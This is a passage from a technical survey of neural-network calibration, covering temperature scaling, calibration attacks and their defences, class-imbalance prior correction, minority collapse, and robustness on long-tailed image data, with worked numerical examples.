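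By 2021 the most accurate networks were no longer the worst calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't rely on convolutions, were both highly accurate and well calibrated. They remained better calibrated than older families after temperature scaling, so the overall scale of their logits doesn't fully explain their advantage.

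Model size does not fully explain the difference. Within most families, larger models still had a somewhat higher calibration error, as in 2017, but they also made fewer mistakes. At any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of convolutional networks.

Minderer and colleagues found that the amount of pretraining, the initial training on a large general dataset, made almost no difference to the calibration of one BiT model after temperature scaling. Versions pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They suspect that the architecture matters most, though they did not isolate its effect.

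Earlier networks tended to be overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, was right on 86.2 percent of images and had an ECE of 0.094. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8 percent, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence was 0.094 below its accuracy, or about 0.77. A system that sends low-confidence cases to a person would then send many that the network had classified correctly.

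A temperature below 1 easily corrects this kind of underconfidence. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the older transformer's to 0.021, leaving ConvNeXt ahead on both accuracy and calibration. Most of ConvNeXt's calibration error therefore came from the overall scale of its logits.

These findings conflict with the 2021 conclusion that accuracy and calibration improve together, but they come from only six models, each trained differently. The underconfidence could be due to the architecture, the pretraining data, or techniques that distort training images and discourage extreme outputs. Hekler and colleagues did not test these possible causes separately.

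### When repair makes calibration worse

Temperature scaling assumes that future images resemble the held-out ones. Hekler and colleagues tested this assumption with 19 kinds of image corruption, such as fog, blur and compression, at five strengths. As the corruption got stronger, all the models became less accurate. The ECE of the older models rose, as in earlier studies, but the ECE of the newer ones fell. On ImageNet-V2, a second set of test photographs collected in the same way as the first, ECE also fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older ones.

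The newer models' confidence did not become a better guide to their accuracy on corrupted images. Corruption usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which brings the two closer together in an underconfident model. Suppose a network is right on 86 percent of clean images with a mean confidence of 0.77. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 70 percent and its mean confidence to 0.68, the gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02. If a temperature fitted on clean images then raises the mean confidence on corrupted images to 0.77, the network becomes overconfident by 0.07.

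Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest strength of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest, and three other repair methods also raised it. Repair helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but increased its calibration error on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. The older ResNet and vision transformer benefited on both sets. Even so, the newer models generally had a lower ECE than the older ones after repair, including under severe shifts.

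The ImageNet results also carried over poorly to medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four pretrained models to breast ultrasounds, children's chest X-rays, retinal scans and the HAM10000 skin images, in datasets of 780 to 109,309 images. On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, ViT and BEiT. Using convolutions mattered more than the age of the model. Temperature scaling worked about as well on the skin images as on ordinary photographs, but less well on the other three datasets.

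On corrupted skin images, calibration error rose with classification error in all four models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from how the newer models were trained, particularly on vast numbers of similar photographs, rather than from their architecture. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE on the corrupted skin images. These scores pool all seven diagnoses, so they could hide much worse calibration on the rarest one.

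### Confidence far from the training data

A network can also be highly confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Many image networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that such a network's confidence approaches 1 as an input grows in almost any direction.

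The proof uses the fact that these networks are linear within regions of the input space. There are finitely many regions, so an input that moves outward along a straight line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate with the distance α:

z(k) = s(k) × α + a(k)

Unless two classes have exactly the same slope s, one logit eventually exceeds the others by a gap that grows with distance without limit. For two classes whose slopes differ by 0.01 and whose constants a are equal, the gap is 1 at a distance of 100, which gives a confidence of 0.73. At a distance of 1,000, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995.

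Temperature scaling only delays this. With T = 10, the network reaches the same confidence at ten times the distance.

These predictions are also very stable. The Lipschitz guarantee from the previous section covers longer input changes as the margin grows, and here the margin grows without limit. Far enough out, no perturbation of a given length can flip the prediction, even if the input is meaningless. Testing for flips under small changes would therefore not reveal a problem.

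The theorem does not apply directly to images, which cannot move outward forever because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. In practice, networks can still give high confidence to images of pure noise.

Some classifiers avoid high confidence on inputs far from their training data. A radial basis function network, for example, scores an input by its closeness to the training examples. When an input is far from all of them, the scores approach zero, so the network assigns each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

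For ordinary networks, Hein and colleagues propose adding noise images to the training data and penalising high confidence on them. This alone left some highly confident predictions close to the noise images, so a stronger version penalises the highest confidence found near each noise image. The stronger version greatly reduced confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated datasets, while the error rate on the original task stayed similar.

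### Perturbations that change only the confidence

Robust accuracy and label stability depend only on the predicted class, so an attacker can make a network's confidence unreliable without affecting either measure. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) studied this threat on three image datasets. One attack lowered the confidence of every prediction, another raised it, and another moved it to a random value. The most damaging attack lowered confidence on right answers and raised it on wrong ones, which requires knowing the correct labels. The table gives their results for CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-50 was right on 88.1 percent of images and a vision transformer on 93.5 percent, before and after the attacks.

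| Attack on confidence | ResNet-50: ECE | ResNet-50: mean confidence | Transformer: ECE | Transformer: mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.064 | 0.882 |
| Lowered | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| Raised | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.043 | 0.974 |
| Random | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.549 | 0.471 |
| Lowered if right, raised if wrong | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.616 | 0.431 |

Raising the confidence did much less harm than lowering it because both networks were accurate. If every confidence is 1, ECE equals the error rate, which is only 0.119 for the ResNet-50. The transformer was already underconfident, so the attack improved its ECE. The harm would be greater on less accurate predictions. In the earlier example, where half of the rare-class predictions were wrong, a confidence of 1 would exceed their accuracy by 0.50.

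The worst possible ECE follows from a short calculation. Let q be the accuracy and K the number of classes. The confidence of a wrong answer can be at most 1, a gap of 1. The confidence of a right answer cannot fall below 1/K without another class overtaking it, so its gap is at most 1 − 1/K. The weighted total is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

For the ResNet-50 this is 0.99, well above the 0.606 that the strongest attack reached in a limited number of steps.

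Lowering confidence is easier than raising it. Obadinma and colleagues counted the queries an attack needed to change a ResNet-50's confidence on CIFAR-100 images where it started near 0.90. Lowering the confidence by about 0.10 took 8.5 queries on average, while raising it by about as much took 36.5. The softmax function probably accounts for part of the difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 requires the difference between the logits to shrink by 0.81, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 requires that difference to grow by 2.40.

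Attacks that only lower a classifier's confidence are harder to detect than attacks that change its predicted class. Obadinma and colleagues tested three existing detectors on CIFAR-100 images. The detectors' AUROCs for telling attacked images from clean ones were 0.90, 1.00 and 1.00 when a standard attack changed the predicted class, but 0.54, 0.90 and 0.71 when the same type of attack only lowered the confidence.

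### Attacks on graph networks

Confidence can also shift when the input is a network of connections rather than an image. A graph neural network classifies items partly by their links to other items, such as scientific papers by their citations or bank accounts by their transactions. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added or removed a few links to each item they attacked without changing its predicted class.

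On PubMed, a citation network, a model calibrated with temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.055 without attack. An attack that lowered the model's confidence increased the ECE to 0.135, while one that raised its confidence increased it only to 0.062. The effect varied widely between datasets. On a large network of Reddit posts, the same calibration method kept ECE below 0.01 even under the confidence-lowering attack.

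Confidence can also drop sharply without changing the predicted class when the input changes are not designed to mislead the classifier. In a comparison of attack methods, adding or removing links at random reduced confidence by 0.24, while the full attack reduced it by 0.36.

Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. For lowered confidence this is correct in the ideal case. If every confidence falls to 1/K, ECE is the accuracy minus 1/K, which grows with accuracy. For raised confidence their formula gives

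[(K − 2) × accuracy + 1] / K

With ten classes and 90 percent accuracy, this is 0.82. But if every confidence were 1, ordinary ECE would be only 0.10, because 10 percent of the predictions are wrong, and the class-wise error defined in the first section would be 0.02. Both measures fall as accuracy rises, so the claim does not hold for them. The image results are consistent with this, since raising confidence did little damage to accurate networks.

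### Defences against calibration attacks

A good calibration score on clean images offers almost no protection. Obadinma and colleagues tested several defences against their most damaging attack. These are the results for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
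| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling to defend against these attacks, and it was the best defence overall. It moves low confidences into a narrower, higher range, based on the assumption that an accurate network should rarely be unsure. That assumption is risky for a class the network often gets wrong, because low confidence there may be justified, and raising it would then create overconfidence.

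The three leading adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-100 had similar expected calibration errors (ECEs) under attack, between 0.21 and 0.25. However, they were right on only 62 to 69 percent of images, and their ECEs were already between 0.14 and 0.19 without an attack.

Results on other datasets show the same trade-off, in which adversarial training made confidence harder to change but did not make it accurate. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) let attacks change each pixel of an ImageNet image by at most 2 of 255 brightness steps. A ResNet-50's calibration error rose from 0.037 to 0.472, although none of its predicted classes changed. After adversarial training, the worst of the attacks raised it only from 0.090 to 0.135. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a calibration error of 0.207 before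 any attack, higher than the 0.188 that an ordinary network reached under attack.

In Dang and colleagues' tests on graph networks, DCGC was the most stable method. It adjusts the weight of each link. On PubMed, its ECE rose only from 0.055 to 0.065 when the attack lowered confidence.

### Worst-case bounds on calibration

Testing against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger attack, so Emde and colleagues calculate how bad calibration could become under any perturbation up to a given length. They start from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. For each image, this method guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that no perturbation up to a certain length changes the predicted class. It also gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the confidence under those perturbations.

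The simplest bound is for the Brier score, the average squared difference between a prediction's confidence and its correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An attacker cannot change which answers are right, so the worst case puts each right answer at its lower limit and each wrong answer at its upper limit:

worst Brier score = (1/N) × [Σ over right answers (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong answers u²]

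Suppose an attack can lower the confidence of a right answer from 0.80 to 0.60 and raise that of a wrong answer from 0.70 to 0.85. Without an attack, the Brier score over the two answers is (0.04 + 0.49)/2 = 0.265. With one, it is at most (0.16 + 0.7225)/2 = 0.441, and this maximum is exact for the given limits.

ECE is harder to bound because predictions can move between bins, and errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose the bins have width 0.1, confidence in a right answer can fall to 0.62, and confidence in a wrong answer can range from 0.58 to 0.68. The Brier score is worst at 0.62 and 0.68. Both answers are then in the same bin, with an accuracy of 0.50 and a mean confidence of 0.65, so ECE is only 0.15. If confidence in the wrong answer is 0.58, the answers are in different bins and their errors no longer cancel. ECE rises to (0.38 + 0.58)/2 = 0.48, even though confidence in the wrong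 answer has fallen.

Finding the worst ECE requires choosing a bin and a confidence for every prediction at the same time. Emde and colleagues approximate the solution with a numerical search, which found larger errors than the two alternatives they tried but may still miss the true maximum. The result is therefore an estimate of the worst case, without the strict guarantee that the bound on the Brier score provides.

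Estimated worst-case calibration error is high even for adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the lowest error among the most robust of these networks was 0.109 for perturbations of length 0.05 and 0.564 for length 1. Further training on perturbations chosen to damage calibration reduced these figures to about 0.100 and 0.471, with similar guaranteed accuracy. On ImageNet, the improvement was only one or two percent.

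## How class imbalance shifts predictions toward common classes

A network trained mostly on common classes has a sound statistical reason to favour them, even on unperturbed inputs. Its confidence can be accurate on data with the same mix of classes as its training set but badly wrong on data with a different mix. Learning from few examples adds further errors, many of them in the network's last layer. Confidence on rare classes also looks better or worse depending on whether test images are grouped by true or predicted class.

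### The effect of the class prior

Suppose that a wildlife network has only two classes, cow and bobcat, and that 98 percent of its training photographs show cows. The shares 0.98 and 0.02 are the class priors. A new photograph shows a small, blurred animal, and such photographs make up ten times as large a share of bobcat pictures as of cow pictures. Bayes' rule multiplies this evidence by the ratio of the priors:

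P(bobcat | image) / P(cow | image) = [P(image | bobcat) / P(image | cow)] × [P(bobcat) / P(cow)]

Suppose the prior probabilities are 0.02 for bobcat and 0.98 for cow, and an image's features are 10 times as likely for a bobcat as for a cow. The odds of bobcat to cow are then 10 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.204, which gives a bobcat probability of 0.204/1.204, or 0.17. The network should therefore predict "cow" with a confidence of 0.83, although the evidence in the image favours bobcat. With equal priors, the odds would be 10 and the bobcat probability 0.91. With the original priors, the network should predict "bobcat" only if the evidence for it is stronger than 49 to 1.

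Cross-entropy training pushes a network to output each class's share among similar training images, because those outputs give the lowest average loss. The table shows an ideal result for 10,000 photographs with the same class proportions as the training set.

| Evidence in the photograph | Cows | Bobcats | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 to 1 for bobcat | 20 | 80 | bobcat | 0.800 |
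| 10 to 1 for bobcat | 294 | 60 | cow | 0.831 |
| 3.2 to 1 for cow | 9,486 | 60 | cow | 0.994 |

This network is perfectly calibrated. For example, of the 354 photographs with evidence of 10 to 1 for bobcat, 294 (83.1 percent) show cows. No other rule based on the same evidence would classify more photographs in this mix correctly, yet the network misses 120 of the 200 bobcats.

Now suppose a researcher tests the network on 5,000 cows and 5,000 bobcats. Its output for each photograph stays the same, but the photographs with evidence of 10 to 1 now show 1,500 bobcats and 150 cows. The network labels all of these "cow" with confidence 0.83, and only 9 percent of them are cows. Over the whole test, the mean confidence is 0.93 and the accuracy is 0.70. With a separate bin for each confidence value, ECE rises from 0 to 0.31.

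*Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (Sarkar, 2026) reports a small controlled experiment on how much an unbalanced training set can reduce accuracy. The data were synthetic, with ten classes and 30 times as many training examples in the largest class as in the smallest, while the validation and test sets were roughly balanced. Ordinary training reached 16.4 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Training that accounted for the class priors reached 62.9 percent.

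The calibration scores did not reflect this difference. ECE was 0.042 with ordinary training and 0.051 with the better method. The ordinary network gave nearly the same probability to every class, so its low confidence matched its low accuracy. This result differs from the overconfidence in the bobcat example, possibly because Sarkar kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on the balanced validation set. That choice may have favoured versions that had learned little from the unbalanced data.

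### Deriving prior correction

Bayes' rule also gives a way to adapt a network to a new mix. For any number of classes, the probability of class k is proportional to P(image | k) multiplied by the prior of k. If only the priors change, one can divide out the old prior and multiply by the new one:

P_use(k | image) ∝ P_train(k | image) × prior_use(k) / prior_train(k)

Taking logarithms turns this into an adjustment of the logits:

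new logit(k) = logit(k) + ln prior_use(k) − ln prior_train(k)

In the photograph of the small, blurred animal, the bobcat logit starts 1.59 below the cow logit. For a balanced test, the bobcat logit rises by ln(0.5/0.02) = 3.22 and the cow logit falls by 0.67. The bobcat logit then exceeds the cow logit by 2.30, which gives the bobcat probability of 0.91 found above. The same correction makes the network perfectly calibrated on the balanced test.

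Xu, Chai and Yuan (2021), in *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective*, apply the correction during training. They add the logarithm of each class's training prior to its logit while the network learns and leave it out afterwards, so the logits suit a balanced test set. For an unbalanced test set, their printed formula adds the logarithms of the training and test priors, but by the derivation above, it should subtract the logarithm of the test prior.

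The derivation assumes that pictures of each class look the same in training and in use. Li and Zhang (2025) state this assumption in *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification*. The assumption fails if, for example, the training pictures of bobcats were all taken in summer and the network is then used on pictures of bobcats in snow.

Prior correction also assumes that the network's probabilities were right for the training mix. Suppose that prolonged training has doubled all the logits, so that bobcat's logit is 3.18 below cow's. The correction still adds 3.89 to the difference, which puts bobcat only 0.71 ahead and gives it a probability of 0.67 instead of the correct 0.91.

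Correcting for the wrong class mix makes a network overconfident on the rare class. If a developer corrects the wildlife network for a balanced test but then uses it on the original mix, it labels 454 of 10,000 photographs "bobcat" with a mean confidence of 0.93, but only 140 of those 454 (31 percent) show bobcats.

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports the same problem with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Models trained on artificially rebalanced data strongly overestimated the probability of the rare outcome, especially when the outcome was rarer. Their AUROC did not improve. This would be expected from Bayes' rule for two classes, because rebalancing adds the same amount to every logit difference, which leaves the order of the cases, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

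### Larger classifier weights for common classes

Real networks do not learn the ideal probabilities exactly. Part of the problem lies in the last layer, which turns a list of features h into logits. Each class k has its own list of weights w(k), and apart from a small constant its logit is

logit(k) = length of w(k) × length of h × cos(angle between w(k) and h)

A class with a longer weight vector gets a higher logit at the same angle. Suppose the feature vector h has length 4. It lies at 40 degrees to the rare class's weight vector, which has length 1, and at 60 degrees to the common class's weight vector, which has length 2. The features match the rare class better, but its logit is 3.1 and the common class's logit is 4. If both weight vectors had length 1, the rare class would have the higher logit, 3.1 compared with 2.

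Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found that classes with more training images have longer weight vectors. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*, attributed this to cross-entropy training, which keeps enlarging the logits. Common classes supply most of the examples, so training lengthens their vectors the most.

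Kang and colleagues tested whether the features or the last layer caused the poor results on rare classes. They trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet-LT in the ordinary way, then retrained either the last layer alone or the whole network, sampling equally from all classes. The table shows percent accuracy on a balanced test set.

| Training | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
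|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Last layer retrained | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |
| Whole network retrained | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |

The original features evidently contained much more information about rare classes than the original last layer used. Partly evening out the weight lengths, without any retraining, raised overall accuracy almost as much, to 49.4 percent, so uneven lengths were an important part of the problem. *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective* (2021) also links rebalancing methods to more even weights on CIFAR-10-LT.

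Even after retraining, accuracy on the rarest classes was less than half that on the most common ones, and better weights cannot add features that the network never learned.

The long weight vectors are partly related to the class prior. A network must raise the logits of common classes to fit the class frequencies in its training data, and longer vectors are one way to do so. This method is imprecise because a longer vector multiplies a logit, whereas Bayes' rule adds a fixed amount to it. The resulting bias varies from image to image, so a fixed prior correction cannot remove it completely.

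### Minority collapse

Very strong imbalance can also make rare classes indistinguishable from each other. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) call this minority collapse in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They predicted it from a simplified model that keeps only the last layer and replaces everything below it with features that the optimisation can choose freely, as long as their average size stays within a limit. A second limit applies to the weights.

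If all classes have the same number of examples, the loss is lowest when their weight vectors are as far apart as possible. If some classes are much larger, they dominate the average loss, which is then lowest when the common classes' vectors are spread out and the rare classes' vectors are closer together. Fang and colleagues proved that the differences between the rare classes' vectors shrink to zero as the imbalance grows without limit. Their numerical solutions suggest that these vectors already coincide at a finite imbalance.

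Once the rare classes' vectors coincide, those classes all get the same logit. Suppose the network gives three merged rare classes a total probability of 0.60, or 0.20 each. A common class with 0.40 then wins, even though the image more probably belongs to one of the rare classes. Prior correction can shift the total towards the rare classes, but if they are equally rare, it adds the same amount to each logit and cannot separate them. Since none of the three can have a probability above one third, collapse by itself makes the network miss rare classes rather than predict them confidently.

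Fang and colleagues then looked for collapse in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They kept some classes at full size and cut the others. With seven common classes, the rare classes' vectors in an 18-layer ResNet merged at an imbalance ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST. At those ratios, each rare class had only one or two images.

These ratios are far higher than the 100 in the usual benchmarks or the 58 in the HAM10000 skin images, so complete collapse is unlikely to explain most results on those datasets. However, the vectors of rare classes were already closer together than those of common classes at lower ratios, and stronger weight decay made the collapse happen earlier.

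In another experiment, the rare classes kept the same five or six images each, while the common classes grew from the same size to 1,000 times larger. Accuracy on the rare classes fell, in some cases below 10 percent. This drop is not due to collapse alone, because adding common images also changes the class prior.

### Memorising a few examples

The smallest class in CIFAR-100-LT has five training images. A large network can fit all five without learning what other members of the class look like. Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2023) note in *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* that the usual remedies for imbalance, such as showing rare examples more often, still leave networks prone to this overfitting.

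Training can also make a network more certain about a rare class than the few examples justify. Suppose that all five training images with a certain feature belong to a rare class. Minimizing cross-entropy then pushes the predicted probability of that class toward 1 whenever the feature appears. But even if only 55 percent of all images with the feature belonged to the class, all five images in a random sample would belong to it 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ = 0.05). For a common class with 500 such images, the share would have to be 99.4 percent to give the same 5 percent chance. A network that is almost certain in both cases may therefore be right about the common class but badly overconfident about the rare one.

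Repeating the rare images does not give a network new information about the rare classes. Fang and colleagues trained a network on a version of Fashion-MNIST in which each common class had 1,000 times as many images as each rare class. They showed the network each rare image 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times as often as each common image. The highest rate balanced the classes and reduced the merging of the rare classes' weight vectors, but it never gave the best test accuracy. This would be expected if the network was memorising the repeated images, though the experiment did not measure memorisation directly.

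### How often rare classes are mistaken for common ones

Li and Zhang measured the combined result of these effects with the False Head Rate, the share of images from rare classes that a network assigns to common classes. It leaves out confusions between two rare classes. With half of the classes counted as rare and ordinary cross-entropy training, they found the following rates:

| Dataset | Rare-class images assigned to common classes |
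|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 73.0% |
| DermaMNIST | 52.7% |
| ImageNet-LT | 12.8% |

DermaMNIST is a small-image version of HAM10000. The low rate on ImageNet-LT may reflect a milder version of the dataset, since accuracy in this study was 44 percent even on the rarest third of classes. Kang and colleagues measured 7.7 percent accuracy on their rarest group, though the two studies define these groups differently.

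Li and Zhang also give rates with 25 and 75 percent of the classes counted as rare, but they seem to have swapped the labels. They report that the network assigned 91.3 percent of images from the rarest 75 percent of CIFAR-100-LT classes to common classes. Their accuracy figures imply that it classified at least 21 percent of those images correctly, so the rate could not exceed 79 percent. A rate of 91.3 percent is plausible for the rarest 25 percent of classes.

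Some of these mistakes can be very stable. In the bobcat example, 60 bobcats look more like cows than like bobcats, and the network labels them "cow" with a margin of 5.06. The 9,486 cows with the same evidence have the same margin, so changing the wrong predictions takes as large a change in the logits as changing the correct ones.

### Grouping by true class and by predicted class

Studies of class imbalance report errors in confidence that seem to conflict but can occur in the same predictions. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, Wallace and Dahabreh found in 2012 that standard calibration methods give members of rare classes probabilities that are too low. Others describe networks as overconfident on rare classes. The wildlife network's predictions fit both descriptions. The table groups them in two ways, first with the class mix of the training data and then on the balanced test.

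| Group | Confidence, training mix | Accuracy, training mix | Confidence, balanced test | Accuracy, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cows | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| True bobcats | 0.867 | 0.400 | 0.867 | 0.400 |
| Predicted cows | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.960 | 0.625 |
| Predicted bobcats | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.995 |

On photographs of bobcats, the network gives the bobcat class an average probability of only 0.37, which looks far too low. Yet its average confidence on the same photographs is 0.87 and its accuracy is 0.40, which looks like severe overconfidence. Average confidence is higher than the average bobcat probability because confidence is the probability of the predicted class, which is cow for 60 percent of the bobcats. When the network gives cow a high probability, little is left for bobcat, so the low bobcat probability and the overconfidence reflect the same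 error.

Neither figure is evidence of bad calibration, because the rows for true cows and true bobcats are identical in both mixes, even though the network is perfectly calibrated on the training mix and has an ECE of 0.31 on the balanced test. When results are grouped by predicted class instead of true class, the gaps are zero on the training mix, but on the balanced test the cow predictions are overconfident by 0.34 and the bobcat predictions are underconfident by 0.20.

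Calibration is defined for a given output, not for a given true class. Someone who looked only at rainy days would find that even a perfect weather forecaster had given rain an average chance below 100 percent. The size of the shortfall follows from a short calculation. In a calibrated network, a share p of the images with rare-class probability p are truly rare, so each value of p counts among the rare images in proportion to p. Their average probability is therefore

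average of p² / average of p

where both averages run over all images. For the wildlife network this is 0.00745/0.02 = 0.37. It reaches 1 only if every probability is exactly 0 or 1, that is, if the network never has any doubt.

The same problem affects the Brier score when researchers calculate it separately for each true class. Lower scores are better, and the perfectly calibrated wildlife network scores 0.002 on cows and 0.52 on bobcats. Correcting the network for a balanced test and then using it on the original mix improves the bobcat score to 0.18, but the network is no longer calibrated and its overall Brier score worsens from 0.013 to 0.083.

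According to *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving*, Wallace and Dahabreh used a score of this kind, the Brier score of the rare class. They lowered it by combining models trained on data from which they had removed many common examples. The overall score did not get worse, so their method may have done more than shift predictions towards the rare class, which the rare-class score alone could not have shown.

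*Towards a data-driven system for personalized cervical cancer risk stratification* reports Brier scores for six models, grouped by the patient's true state. The scores range from 0.02 to 0.08 for normal results and from 0.70 to 0.86 for high-grade abnormalities. The paper concludes that the models are strongly biased towards the normal state. The models do assign low probabilities to high-grade abnormalities in patients who have them, which matters for screening, but a calibrated model with limited evidence would show a similar pattern.

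### Measured calibration by class

Li and Zhang measured calibration by class group, which few recent studies have done. They divided the classes into thirds by size and used the largest softmax output as confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.115 for the most common third, 0.183 for the middle third and 0.368 for the rarest. AUC, which appears to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.88 for the most common third to 0.62 for the rarest.

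These differences are large, but the paper does not specify the dataset or whether it groups images by true or predicted class. If it groups them by true class, as it does for the accuracy figures, a network that misses many rare images would be expected to have a high ECE on the rarest third, however well calibrated it is. If it groups them by predicted class, the network's rare-class predictions are much less reliable than its confidence suggests.

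Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on long-tailed data were more overconfident overall than networks trained on balanced data. On ImageNet-LT, a 50-layer ResNet classified 45.7 percent of test images correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.137. A 152-layer version reached 48.7 percent, with an ECE of 0.145. But they concluded that common and medium-sized classes are more prone to overconfidence than rare ones, because the network gives common classes probabilities close to 1.

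This agrees with the balanced test in the table above, where the cow predictions were overconfident and the bobcat predictions were not. The ImageNet-LT test set is also balanced, so part of the measured overconfidence must come from the change in class mix between training and testing. Zhong and colleagues did not separate that part from the overconfidence the network would show on data with the training mix.

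Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, sorted predictions by confidence instead of class. With ordinary training data, the gaps between confidence and accuracy were largest among the least confident predictions. With long-tailed data, they were largest among predictions of medium confidence. The researchers attribute this shift to medium-sized classes, which produce many moderately confident mistakes. Their plot does not separate the classes, however, so it could fail to show a fault confined to rare-class predictions.

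## Whether rare classes are more sensitive to small changes

Under attack, networks classify images from rare classes correctly far less often than images from common ones. Much of this gap exists before the attack, because networks already misclassify many images from rare classes. Among the images that a network classifies correctly before the attack, the attack still tends to cause errors on a larger share in rare classes, but the difference ranges from slight to very large across datasets. Some classes are also much more sensitive than others even when all have the same number of training images.

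### Robust accuracy and boundary error

Suppose an attacker tests a wildlife network on 100 cows and 100 bobcats.

| | Cows | Bobcats |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 90 | 30 |
| Right under attack | 60 | 20 |
| Right answers lost | 30 | 10 |
| Share of right answers lost | 33% | 33% |

The attack flipped one in three correct answers for both cows and bobcats, so by this measure the two classes are equally sensitive. Robust accuracy is lower for bobcats (20 percent, compared with 60 percent for cows) only because the network misclassified 70 of the bobcats before the attack.

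Researchers often split robust accuracy into two parts:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy − boundary error

Boundary error is the share of all images that the network classifies correctly but an attack can make it misclassify. In the example, it is 30 points for cows and 10 for bobcats, which wrongly suggests that cows are more sensitive. Boundary error can't exceed clean accuracy, which is the accuracy without an attack, so a class with a clean accuracy of 30 percent can't lose more than 30 points.

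Dividing boundary error by clean accuracy gives the share of correct answers lost, which is a fairer way to compare classes. This measure is still imperfect because the few rare-class images that a network classifies correctly may not be typical of their class, and it ignores changes from one wrong class to another. Most studies report only clean and robust accuracy, but the share can be calculated from them.

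### Adversarial training on long-tailed data

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) published the first systematic study of the question, *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*. They trained networks on balanced and long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy for each class. Networks trained on the long-tailed data had lower clean accuracy on rarer classes, and after adversarial training their robust accuracy was also lower on those classes. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and here the drop was largest for the rare classes.

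The common classes, however, became more robust than they were with balanced training data. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the network's bias towards common classes, which moves the decision boundary away from common images and closer to rare ones. An attack then has to change a common image more to move it across the boundary.

They then combined adversarial training with various existing methods for imbalanced data. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 50, averaged over all classes of the balanced test set. The attack, AutoAttack, could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps.

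| Added to adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.3% | 28.2% | 34.2 points | 55% |
| Class-aware bias | 74.5% | 30.6% | 43.9 points | 59% |
| Class-aware margin | 63.2% | 28.7% | 34.5 points | 55% |
| Cosine classifier | 56.6% | 27.2% | 29.4 points | 52% |

Class-aware bias, the training-time prior correction from the previous section, raised clean accuracy by 12.1 points but robust accuracy by only 2.4, so about four fifths of the gain disappeared under attack. This is what we would expect if the correction moves the decision boundary just far enough to classify more rare images correctly. Those images would still be close to the boundary, so a small change to them could make the classifier wrong again.

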